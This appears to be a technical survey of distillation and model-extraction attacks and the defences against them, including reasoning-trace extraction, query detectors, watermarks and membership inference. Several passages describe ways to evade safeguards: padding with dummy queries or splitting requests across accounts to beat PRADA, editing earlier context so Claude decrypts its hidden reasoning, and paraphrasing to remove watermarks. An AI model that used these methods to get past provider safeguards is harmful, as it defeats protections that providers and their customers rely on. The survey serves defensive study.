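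An attacker may need little from a model's answers to copy it. In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025), which includes attacks on services that return only labels, the attacker first trains the copy on synthetic images. On CIFAR-10, one such copy reached 80.6% accuracy before the attacker sent any queries. It reached 87% after 5,000 queries and 87.86% after 200,000, while the original scored 93%. Restricting the output could have affected only the gain of about seven points that came from queries.

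Returning only hard labels also makes a model less useful to honest users. A clinic that sends uncertain scans to a radiologist, for example, cannot tell from a bare label which scans are uncertain. Withholding this information only delays copying, since attackers can now recover even the exact weights of some small networks from labels alone.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

Suppose a language model tries three ways to repair a program, rejects two after testing them, and returns a one-line correction. A student model trained on the correction learns only that line, while one trained on the reasoning trace can also learn how to test an idea and when to abandon it. The Frontier Model Forum calls traces a prime target for distillation because they reflect how a model reaches its output. Providers therefore show users only a summary of the trace. Some also send the full trace with the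 answer, encrypted so that users cannot read it.

Jiang compared nine simple defences and found that removing the reasoning made a student model much worse at mathematics. That student received no summaries of the reasoning, so the result does not show how much a student can learn from a summary.

OpenAI tested summaries directly and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The most detailed account is a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). An "Astra"-class teacher model worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two copies of the same student model, one on the summaries that users would see and the other on the exact traces. Both students then received light reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

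OpenAI gave the students two cybersecurity tests. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers. The token budget in the table limits how much a student may write while working on a problem.

| Test | Stage of training | Token budget | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
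| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

At the largest budget, exact traces produced the better student on both tests, before and after reinforcement learning. At the small budget, they produced the worse student on ExploitBench, possibly because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and uses up the budget before it finishes. A copier who wants the best possible model will probably use the large budget, so this result does little to weaken OpenAI's case.

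OpenAI concluded that training a student on enough exact traces passes on skills beyond the tasks the teacher was doing, even when those tasks were legitimate. But after reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries still scored 73% as high as the student trained on exact traces on ExploitBench, and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. Measuring how much the summaries contributed would require comparing these scores with those of a third student that had the same reinforcement learning but no distillation.

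### How often attackers get the hidden reasoning

Hiding a reasoning trace helps only if users can't trick the model into revealing it. The campaign that OpenAI stopped in the summer of 2026 aimed to do that. Since then, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse such requests and now runs classifiers that check prompts and outputs for leaks. The output check covers the values a model passes to external tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

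To measure the effect, OpenAI had six kinds of attacker model try to extract reasoning, using only the information an outside user would have. The attackers adapted their approach to the replies. Webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026) reports that the average success rate against reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Against reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

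If every successful attempt yielded one trace, someone collecting 10,000 traces from current requests as training data would need about 44,000 attempts at the old rate and 1.1 million at the new one. The larger volume is also harder to hide. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates a similar effect for the company's own new measures, a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that distillers harvest.

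GPT-6.2 Astra is a newer model with newer safeguards, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. OpenAI has begun to add some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI did not report how often the safeguards block legitimate requests. That rate matters because a service that refused every question about its reasoning would also have an attack success rate near zero.

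### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

A capable copier is likely to follow distillation with reinforcement learning. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the defences still work after that second step. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford, first compared distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning, using the same mathematics questions each time. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, except for the smallest student, which had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. They lacked the computing power to run reinforcement learning themselves on students above 3 billion parameters, so they tested the combination only up to that size. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, a set of problems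 about as hard as MATH-500.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |

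Combining distillation with reinforcement learning gave the highest average for all five students. The gain over reinforcement learning alone ranged from half a point for the two larger Qwen students to more than six points for Llama and Gemma. In these tests, a copier who started from either of those Qwen models would therefore gain little by stealing answers, so a defence against the theft would make little difference.

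Javaheri and colleagues explain the pattern by what each kind of training rewards. Distillation minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's distribution $p_t$ to the student's distribution $p_s$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_s) = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

The divergence between teacher and student becomes large if the student almost never gives an answer that the teacher often gives. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by two correct methods, half the time each. One student uses the first method 98% of the time and the second 1%, and is wrong 1% of the time. A second student uses each method 40% of the time and is wrong 20% of the time. The divergence is 1.62 for the first student and 0.22 for the second student, so distillation favours the second student. Reinforcement learning rewards only correctness, so it favours the first student, which is right 99%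 of the time, over the second student, which is right 80% of the time.

The researchers measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning improved the first attempt more, while distillation helped more when the student had many attempts, up to 128. A distilled student thus makes more mistakes but can sometimes solve more kinds of problem.

The order of training matters for the same reason. Reinforcement learning can reward a solution only if the student finds it. If a student solves a problem once in 200 attempts and gets eight attempts during training, it has about a 4% chance of finding a solution. If distillation first raises its success rate to one in ten, the chance is 57%. The stolen traces therefore only have to make the student succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then improve it further.

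The student Qwen2.5-Math-7B was an exception, reaching 84.7% with distillation but only 79.3% with reinforcement learning. This model tends to write Python code and then guess the code's output, often correctly. Reinforcement learning rewarded the habit, but distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no such code.

### Poisoned traces after further training

Javaheri and colleagues then tested antidistillation sampling, which makes a teacher favour tokens that should mislead a student. They trained the smallest Qwen student on traces with low, mild and high levels of poisoning, which lowered the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. Straight after distillation, the poisoned students performed worse than a student trained on clean traces. After reinforcement learning, the students with low and mild poisoning had almost caught up with the one trained on clean traces,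 and they did better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning.

High poisoning did lasting damage, but a teacher that loses 86% of its performance is useless to customers. The researchers think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial service.

This was not a very demanding test of whether the damage lasts. Clean distillation raised the same student's score only 1.3 points above reinforcement learning alone (see table), so a defence that merely made the traces worthless could have lowered the score by no more than that. The gain was 3.3 points on Minerva Math and zero on MATH-500. A Llama or Gemma student would have gained more from clean distillation. The result still shows that an early drop in a student's score is poor evidence of lasting protection. The case study was antidistillation sampling, so it doesn't show how well defences that rewrite traces or delete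 sentences from them would hold up under reinforcement learning.

### Copying from summaries and answers

For the experiments with summaries, Javaheri and colleagues used a Llama student with 3 billion parameters, for which distillation makes a clearer difference. They chose it partly because reinforcement learning can produce spurious gains in Qwen models. They started with an open teacher whose full reasoning traces they had, and used another model to summarise each trace, keeping the main steps and results but not the full derivations. A weak language model then expanded the summaries and answers into approximate reasoning. This text had to teach the student something useful, but it did not have to match the hidden trace.

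After distillation alone, the student trained on expanded summaries was less accurate than the one trained on full traces. After reinforcement learning, the two were essentially equal on Minerva Math and MATH-500, and both did clearly better than a student that skipped distillation. The researchers left the easier GSM8K out of this comparison because copiers would want harder skills, but they note that expanded summaries sometimes made the student lose more of its existing ability on it.

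They repeated the experiment with the summaries that three commercial models return: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They also obtained full traces from Claude and GPT, through an extraction attack that they had reported to the companies. Google had already blocked the attack, so there were no full Gemini traces to compare with. For Claude and GPT, students trained on summaries and students trained on full traces again reached similar accuracy after reinforcement learning. All three companies agreed to let the results be published.

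Mathematics may make this kind of copying unusually easy. The visible answer to a mathematics problem often contains a worked solution, which gives the user much of the reasoning even without a summary. The study covers only mathematics, small students and commercial models below the top of each company's range. The researchers expect similar results for software agents, which show intermediate output as they work, but have not tested this.

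### Do the two studies conflict?

OpenAI found that student models learn more from exact traces than from summaries, while the Oxford study by Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries are about as good. The results are compatible because the experiments differed in several ways. In the Oxford study, the student models learned from the answers and from summaries that another model had expanded, whereas OpenAI's student learned from the summaries as users see them. An expanded summary gives the student complete steps to imitate, so the lack of expansion may explain part of the gap that OpenAI found.

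The tasks also differed in length. The Oxford students could write at most 2,048 tokens per answer, and OpenAI's could write about 250 times as much at the largest budget. A summary can keep nearly every step of a short calculation, but not of hours of work on a program. At OpenAI's smallest budget, which is closer to the Oxford setting, the student trained on summaries was ahead on ExploitBench.

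In OpenAI's results, the student trained on summaries did some of the catching up that the Oxford study describes. On SEC-bench Pro, it scored 11% as high as its rival before reinforcement learning and 80% as high afterwards. On ExploitBench, it rose only from 68% to 73% of its rival's score, and the gap in percentage points widened. OpenAI used only light reinforcement learning, and a longer run might or might not have closed more of the gap. An experiment with expanded summaries, exact traces and a large student on long cybersecurity tasks would show which difference matters most.

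With the extraction rate down from 54.0% to 0.2%, attackers rarely get the exact trace, but they may still be able to copy the model without it. If summaries are enough for short mathematics problems, blocking extraction protects little there. It protects more on long tasks, where exact traces still gave OpenAI's student an advantage of eight to ten points.

### What users lose

Customers who run agents may need the reasoning more than the copier does. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to withholding it because users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an agent did. O’Shei accepts that a trace is not always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, which can let a user stop the agent before it does damage.

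A summary partly meets this need. Suppose an agent asked to tidy a folder reasons that deleting the old files would be quicker. The user can intervene if the summary mentions deletion, but may not be able to if it mentions only reorganising the folder. A provider that hides the full trace from customers can still monitor it, but customers then depend on the provider to notice the problem, and the provider may not know which files matter to them.

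Hidden reasoning also causes problems for developers whose programs edit a conversation as it grows. According to 日本時事新聞, GPT-6.2 ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a program shortens an earlier message or replaces it with a summary, the system discards all the reasoning after that point. The model must then redo the reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to the history without rewriting it, or to shorten it with the company's own tool.

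Javaheri and colleagues cite evidence that summaries also keep models from revealing memorised passwords and access keys. This protection and the extra work for a copier are reasons to keep using summaries even if they don't stop distillation.

### Judging requests in batches

Withholding more would hurt customers as well as copiers. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematician who asks for a proof. A copier may send the same request, and the provider cannot remove steps for one without removing them for the other. They conclude that a defence applied to single responses will probably fail whenever a response contains enough information to rebuild approximate reasoning.

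They make an exception for dangerous subjects, where a provider can refuse to answer at all. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined cybersecurity requests, which reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to copy that skill. The refusals also affect legitimate security researchers, but a provider may accept that within one sensitive field.

For everything else, they propose batch-level defences, which judge a set of related requests together. Besides distillation, these could catch people who use a model to grade a rival's answers, which requires no reasoning trace, or who send large numbers of prompts to find ways around its safeguards. Related requests are hard to link while the campaign is still running because copiers spread them over many accounts and locations. As far as the researchers can tell from published reports, providers have so far linked them only afterwards.

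## Can extraction be detected, or proved afterwards?

A provider can try to detect extraction as it happens by monitoring queries or the accounts that send them. If that fails, the provider can examine a suspected copy for traces of the original. A false positive may lead the provider to block an honest customer in the first case, or to wrongly accuse a rival of theft in the second.

### Watching the distances between queries

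Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, proposed a detector that measures the distances between queries and ignores the content of each one. They expected the distances between an honest customer's pictures to follow roughly a bell curve. Many early attacks made new pictures by altering old ones by a fixed amount, which produces the same few distances repeatedly.

For each new query, PRADA finds the nearest stored query from the same customer that received the same class, and records the distance. To save memory, it stores the new query only if that distance is large enough. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards outliers and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$, which is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. If $W$ falls below a threshold set by the owner, PRADA raises an alarm.

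The table shows three attacks on a model that reads MNIST digits, at a threshold of 0.96. Simulated honest customers caused no false alarms at that threshold.

| Attack | Length of attack | Queries before the alarm | Dummy queries needed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small alterations of real digits | 1,600 | 120 | 14,274 |
| Larger alterations towards random classes | 1,600 | 130 | 4,764 |
| Random images, then a search for class boundaries | 10,000 | 5,560 | 79,980 |

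The first two attacks began with 100 real digits, so PRADA needed only 20 or 30 altered ones to detect them. Attacks using traffic signs were harder to detect. At the threshold that produced no false alarms, PRADA missed the attack with larger alterations because the distances between its queries happened to resemble those between honest users' queries. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries but caused many false alarms on series of pictures like those a car takes as it approaches a sign.

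Juuti and colleagues counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, and their rate on the other traffic-sign data was 0.1%. If the blocks were independent, a customer who sends 6,000 queries would have about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm at that rate.

An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries so that the distances between queries fit a bell curve. At 50 cents per 1,000 queries, this would raise the cost of the first attack in the table from 80 cents to about 8 dollars. Using several accounts is cheaper. PRADA examines each customer separately and runs its test only after collecting more than 100 distances, so an attacker could send the same 1,600 queries through 16 accounts without being tested.

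Attackers who use natural photographs may not need either trick. *D-ADD* describes a simulation of Knockoff Nets that sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier. The distances between its queries looked about as regular as those between honest ones, and *D-ADD* concludes that PRADA is unsuitable against this attack and attacks that generate their own images. Similar detectors look for attackers trying to fool a model rather than copy it. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derived upper limits on how many of those attacks a detector can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

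### A limit on detectors that see only queries

If a common assumption in cryptography holds, no efficient detector can both leave honest customers alone and stop everyone whose queries could reveal the model, for models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute. A detector that did both would force attackers to send honest-looking queries, and the model would be safe as long as nobody could learn it from those.

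The assumption concerns a puzzle called Learning Parity with Noise. Someone secretly chooses some positions in a string of bits. You receive many random strings, each with a note of whether the chosen positions contain an odd or even number of ones, but some of the notes are wrong. If all the notes were right, you could find the positions by solving linear equations. With errors, no efficient method is known. The proof assumes that none exists, and that even some time limits far longer than polynomial would be too short to solve the puzzle.

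An attacker can disguise the queries that would reveal a model by adding masks that look random to anyone without a secret key. The masked queries look like ordinary random inputs to the detector, but the attacker can use the key to learn the model from the answers. Blocking these queries would also block honest customers.

The theorem covers a particular class of models and simple, known distributions of honest queries. It describes what happens as models grow, without estimating the resources needed to attack any existing one, and does not provide a practical attack on a chatbot. It also assumes that the detector has access only to queries. A provider may also know who paid for an account or where its traffic comes from, and disguising the queries does not hide that evidence.

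### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a provider has one million accounts, of which 0.1% are extracting the model. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 1,899 flagged accounts, or 47%, are extracting. The detector wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, but honest accounts outnumber extracting ones 999 to 1. If the provider ran the test every day for a month and the errors were independent, it would flag about 29,500 honest accounts at least once.

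A second test helps if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Suppose it catches 90% of the extracting accounts that the first test flagged and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Both tests would then flag about 810 extracting accounts and 10 honest ones, so nearly 99% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but another 90 extracting accounts would be missed.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes two-stage screening for a different problem, blocking harmful conversations. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. The first can raise more false alarms because it doesn't refuse anything by itself.

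Linking accounts also strengthens weak evidence. The detector in the example would flag three or more accounts in only about one in 6,700 groups of 100 honest accounts, but would flag about 90 accounts in a group of 100 extracting ones. This calculation again assumes that errors are independent, which they may not be if a company runs the same unusual program on 100 accounts and triggers 100 false alarms.

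### From single accounts to networks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how the company uses such links. Anthropic looks for irregular activity and for account metadata that point to a network of resellers, then tries to attribute the whole network to one organisation instead of banning accounts one by one. If an account shows signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, Anthropic can require the user to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

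Anthropic reports that a campaign it attributes to Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections that disguised the operators' location. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group, so banning a single group may not be enough. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared connection could reveal the reseller but not which company sent a particular request.

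Linking accounts can also implicate innocent people, because resellers sometimes use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. A provider that bans every account connected to a network may therefore cut off a customer whose key was stolen.

Some of the methods in the September report leave little for a query detector to find. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded requests from users of its own Kimi model to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. These requests would look natural because real users wrote them. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from services that passed users' requests to Claude. A company that buys transcripts doesn't need an account with the provider.

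Attackers test the defences too. Anthropic saw one laboratory send more than 12,000 requests, each with a different method of extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A detector trained on last month's requests therefore has to catch new ones that use methods already shown to work.

### Anthropic's combined defences

Anthropic estimated, based on early evidence, that its new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, or around 90 to 99%. The estimate was published on 12 October 2026 and appears in a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

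According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the company found that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%.

Anthropic combined three kinds of measure:

1. It restricted who can reuse encrypted reasoning, and in what conversation.
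2. It added a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, for example by asking Claude to translate it or to write it between certain tags.
3. It made repeated attempts more expensive, with tighter usage limits and, from 24 September, charges for blocked requests.

It also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attack.

The first measure has the largest effect on honest developers. Claude's interface returns its reasoning as an encrypted block, which the developer's program sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it. Attackers had found that they could edit the part of the conversation that came before the block and get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface now checks that the block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that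 produced it, and returns an error if it doesn't.

On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, this applies to every API account. On four other models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic sees most distillation-related abuse among new accounts. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use that block, so banned distillers find it harder to continue saved conversations from a new account.

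Some legitimate programs also edit conversations, for example by shortening old messages to save space, inserting reminders or changing the available tools halfway through a task. Their developers must now either make these changes with Anthropic's own tools, some of which are still in beta, or let the interface drop the reasoning. Anthropic warns that dropping the reasoning can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, and recommends it only as a temporary solution. Users of Anthropic's own applications, such as Claude Code, don't have to change anything.

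许 reports that the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, an agent that sends 5,000 requests a day could have up to five blocked by mistake, and its owner would have to pay for them. Wrongly blocking a request does less harm than wrongly banning an account, but a block partway through a long task can waste the work already done.

Anthropic also acknowledges losing what it describes as meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It points out that distillers are paying customers, so a provider has a financial reason to do nothing. If other providers do nothing, attackers can move to them. According to the September report, after Z.ai gave up on Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills, it turned to an older Claude model and another company's leading model, whose safeguards its employees considered weaker.

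The fall of 90 to 99% is large, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so the estimate would miss any method that escapes its classifiers. The extraction that remains may also still be useful. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. A cut of 90 to 99% would leave about 30,000 to 300,000 a day, while the Shanghai researchers who copied from o1 in 2024 trained on 10,750 examples. Distillers can also continue to use summaries and final answers, which the estimate doesn't cover.

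### Marks that pass from teacher to student

If a copier escapes detection, the owner can still try to prove where the copy came from. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) distinguishes two ways to check a suspected copy of a classifier. The owner can test for a watermark planted in advance or, if there is none, use the original training data.

A classifier's owner can watermark it by training it to give chosen wrong labels to a set of odd pictures, called triggers. Suppose there are 20 triggers, and an independent ten-class model has a 10% chance of giving each one the chosen label. The chance that it matches at least 12 is about 6 in 100 million. But if the triggers resemble their assigned classes, so that an independent model has a 50% chance of matching each one, the chance of at least 12 matches rises to 25%. The owner should therefore measure the matching rate on independent models before accusing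 anyone.

A copier's queries may never include anything like the triggers, in which case the student model is unlikely to learn the strange labels. *Proof-of-Learning* also notes that attackers may remove watermarks or make them ineffective. Further training on correctly labelled pictures can do this by overwriting the unusual responses. An attacker can also alter or filter the pictures.

For a language model, the mark can be a slight preference for certain words. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding text are used to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half before each token, and the model slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. A student trained on enough of this text may pick up some of the preference, which the owner can then look for in the student's output.

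Without a preference, about half the tokens should be green. If $g$ of $T$ tokens are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}.$$

Suppose 52% of the student's tokens are green. Over 1,000 tokens, $z$ is 1.3, which a model not trained on the owner's outputs would reach about one time in ten. Over 100,000 tokens, $z$ is 12.6, which is practically impossible by chance. The owner must count repeated phrases only once, since a repetition is not new evidence.

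Even a very high $z$ doesn't prove theft, because the watermark can show that a model learned from the marked text but not how its developer obtained the text. Customers publish a chatbot's answers on the web, and another company may collect them there, as DeepSeek said had happened with the base model for R1. Testing many models also increases the risk of a false accusation. If an owner tests 1,000 innocent models using a test with a 0.1% false-positive rate, it should wrongly flag one on average.

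Paraphrasing the answers before training weakens the watermark by replacing many of the chosen tokens. It can also make the student model less accurate, as it did when Liu and colleagues translated answers into French and back.

Further training on unmarked text should also weaken the student's preference for green tokens, because that text does not reinforce it. Within limits, the owner can compensate by collecting more of the student's output. To reach a $z$ of 4, the owner needs 10,000 tokens if 52% are green, but 160,000 if further training has reduced the share to 50.5%.

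### Marks in embeddings

A service that returns only embeddings can't favour particular words, but it can move some of the vectors. EmbMarker, a watermark designed for such services, starts with a secret list of moderately common trigger words and a secret target vector $t$. The more triggers a text contains, the more the service mixes $t$ into the text's normal embedding $e$:

$$e' = \frac{(1-q)\,e + q\,t}{\lVert (1-q)\,e + q\,t \rVert}, \qquad q = \frac{\min(n, m)}{m}$$

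Here $n$ is the number of triggers in the text and $m$ is the number at which the target completely replaces the normal embedding. Suppose $e$ and $t$ are at right angles and $m$ is 4. A text without triggers has a cosine similarity of 0 to the target, where 1 means the same direction. One trigger raises it to 0.32 and two raise it to 0.71. A copy trained on these vectors learns to shift its embeddings toward the target in the same way.

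To test a suspected copy, the owner submits some texts full of triggers and others without any, and compares their similarities to $t$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets of similarities. If all 20 trigger texts are closer to $t$ than all 20 ordinary ones, the probability that the two groups would separate completely by chance, in either direction, is about one in 70 billion.

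That probability is valid only if the two sets of texts would have similar vectors without the watermark. If most of the triggers are words about travel, a model trained independently may also place the trigger texts in one region, and the test may give a false positive. The owner can reduce this risk by choosing triggers from many subjects and running the same test on unrelated models. The watermark can also make search results worse for customers. In the example, a text with two triggers has a similarity of only 0.71 to its normal embedding, so it may come up in the wrong searches.

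An attacker can paraphrase each text several times and train the copy on the average of the resulting vectors. Some paraphrases will lack the trigger words, so the average moves less towards the target vector. The attacker can also compare the vectors with those of another embedding model, look for texts whose vectors have shifted unexpectedly, and remove the direction those vectors share. WARDEN, a successor to EmbMarker, uses several target vectors so that removing one direction is not enough to erase the watermark.

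Another successor, WET, applies the same secret linear transformation to every embedding instead of using triggers. To test a suspected copy, the owner reverses the transformation on its vectors and checks how closely they match the original ones. Paraphrasing weakens this watermark less because the embedding of every paraphrase carries it. Further training can still weaken either kind of watermark if it changes how the copy arranges texts in the embedding space, but it may also make the copy a worse substitute.

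### Evidence without a watermark

Dataset inference needs no change to the model, so it can protect one that is already in use. A classifier is usually more confident about examples it trained on, and these tend to lie further from the boundary between classes. A copy can inherit some of that difference. The owner therefore tests whether private training examples lie further from the suspected copy's boundary, on average, than unseen examples of the same kind.

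Suppose the averages are 2.4 and 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With 100 examples per group, the $t$-statistic is 2.83, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about three times in a thousand. With 25 per group, the same difference gives a $t$-statistic of 1.41, which chance would match or exceed about 8% of the time.

A rival's model trained independently on the same public data would show the difference too, so the owner needs examples that nobody else could have used. The comparison can also fail if the private examples were easier to classify. Paraphrasing the original model's answers may disturb the boundaries that the student learns, even though there is no watermark to remove. Further training on other data can also move those boundaries.

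A fingerprint is a pattern that should distinguish one model and its copies from all others. *How To Catch a Distilled Model*, a forum proposal, would create one deliberately, much like a watermark. It selects neurons that are active on between 1% and 50% of inputs and links each one to a secret key. When one of these neurons is active, the model changes the log-probabilities of 256 randomly chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 151,643.

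The owner could test whether a suspect model shows the same changes under the same conditions, using the changes expected from random keys as a baseline. But the 256 tokens make up less than 0.2% of the vocabulary, and an attacker who receives only text would see few of them, so the student might never learn the pattern. Paraphrasing would remove more of the evidence, and further training could change the relevant probabilities. Models with a common ancestor are a risk for fingerprints in general, because they may share a pattern even if neither copied the other.

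*Poster* (2026), a preliminary study from October, tests directly whether a suspected language model learned from another model's answers. It uses shadow models, which the investigator trains to see how copies and innocent models behave. For a measurement $s$ taken from the suspect, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \text{distilled})}{p(s \mid \text{not distilled})}.$$

For example, suppose $s$ is the average loss on a set of the teacher's answers. Innocent shadow models average 1.2 and distilled ones average 0.9, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. A loss of 0.95 is 20 times as likely for a distilled model as for an innocent one. About 0.6% of innocent models would have a loss at least that low, and the investigator can choose a stricter threshold to reduce the risk of a false accusation.

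The method flagged every distilled model in the study and no independent ones. The absence of false positives is stronger evidence when more independent models are tested. If a method flags none of 30 independent models, for instance, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

*Poster* also names three limits. Training shadow models may be expensive at the size of the leading language models. The test assumes that the suspect trained on every answer in the audit set, which an owner may be unable to establish if the copier kept only the best ones. It also assumes that the suspect used the same training procedure as the shadow models. Paraphrasing the answers would break the first assumption, and training the model further would break the second. In either case, the bound on false accusations would no longer be guaranteed.

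## What do a model's outputs reveal about its training data?

Models tend to behave differently on their training data than on other data. Dataset inference uses this difference to help an owner recognise a copy, but it can also help an attacker learn about the people behind the training examples. Membership inference uses it to test whether a known record was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker knows only the name of a class and searches for an input typical of it. In text extraction, the attacker gets a language model to reproduce memorised passages from its training data. These attacks can work from a model's answers alone, whereas reconstructing an input from its embedding requires the embedding itself.

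### Comparing models trained with and without a record

Shokri and colleagues introduced the basic method of membership inference in 2017. The attacker trains shadow models to imitate the target and studies how their outputs differ between records that were in their training data and records that were not.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues, makes this comparison separately for each record. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, describe the steps. The attacker trains some shadow models with the record and others without it, then asks each for the probability $p$ of the correct class. The attack converts $p$ to the score $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose distribution is close to a bell curve, and fits one curve to each group of models. It then compares how well the two curves explain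 the target's own score:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

The target gave the BMW photograph a probability of 0.99326 for "car", a score of about 5. Suppose shadow models trained with the photograph average 5.5, those trained without it average 2.5, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The target's score is then about 20 times as likely if the photograph was in the training data as if it was not. For an easier photograph, the averages might be 5.2 and 5.0. A score of 5 would then be almost no evidence either way, because any good model would score about that high.

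Jebreel and Sánchez tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 256 models, each trained on about half of the pictures. Each model served as the target once. The table includes a version of LiRA that needs less computation, which uses only the shadow models trained without the record, and a simple attack that applies one confidence threshold to every picture. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 50% is no better than guessing.

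| Attack | AUC | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all pictures | 60.0% | 0.097% |
| Cheaper LiRA | 55.6% | 3.26% |
| Full LiRA | 76.5% | 10.27% |

The version of LiRA that needs less computation exposes far more members than the simple threshold when few errors are allowed, but this leak is not visible in the average scores, where the threshold ranks higher. When each attack wrongly names only ten of 10,000 non-members, this version of LiRA would expose 326 of 10,000 members, about 34 times as many as the threshold. At that error rate, the threshold finds members no more often than it wrongly names non-members.

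Much of this leakage came from overfitting. The attacked model's average loss was 71 times as high on new pictures as on its training pictures. Jebreel and Sánchez applied common remedies, such as altering the training pictures more and randomly switching off neurons during training. The full attack then found 2.7% of members, down from 10.3%, and the model's accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1%. Starting from a different network, already trained on public images, reduced the share to 0.5% and raised accuracy to 97.0%.

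The attacks also became less reliable when the attacker had to choose the threshold from shadow models. At a target false-positive rate of 0.001%, with members making up 1% of the candidates, only about two-thirds of the records that LiRA identified as training data for the less overfitted model were members, which weakens any claim that a particular person's record was used. These rates are averages over all pictures, however, and Aerni and colleagues' tests on the most exposed records show why a model's owner should also measure the worst cases.

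### Membership in a language model's training data
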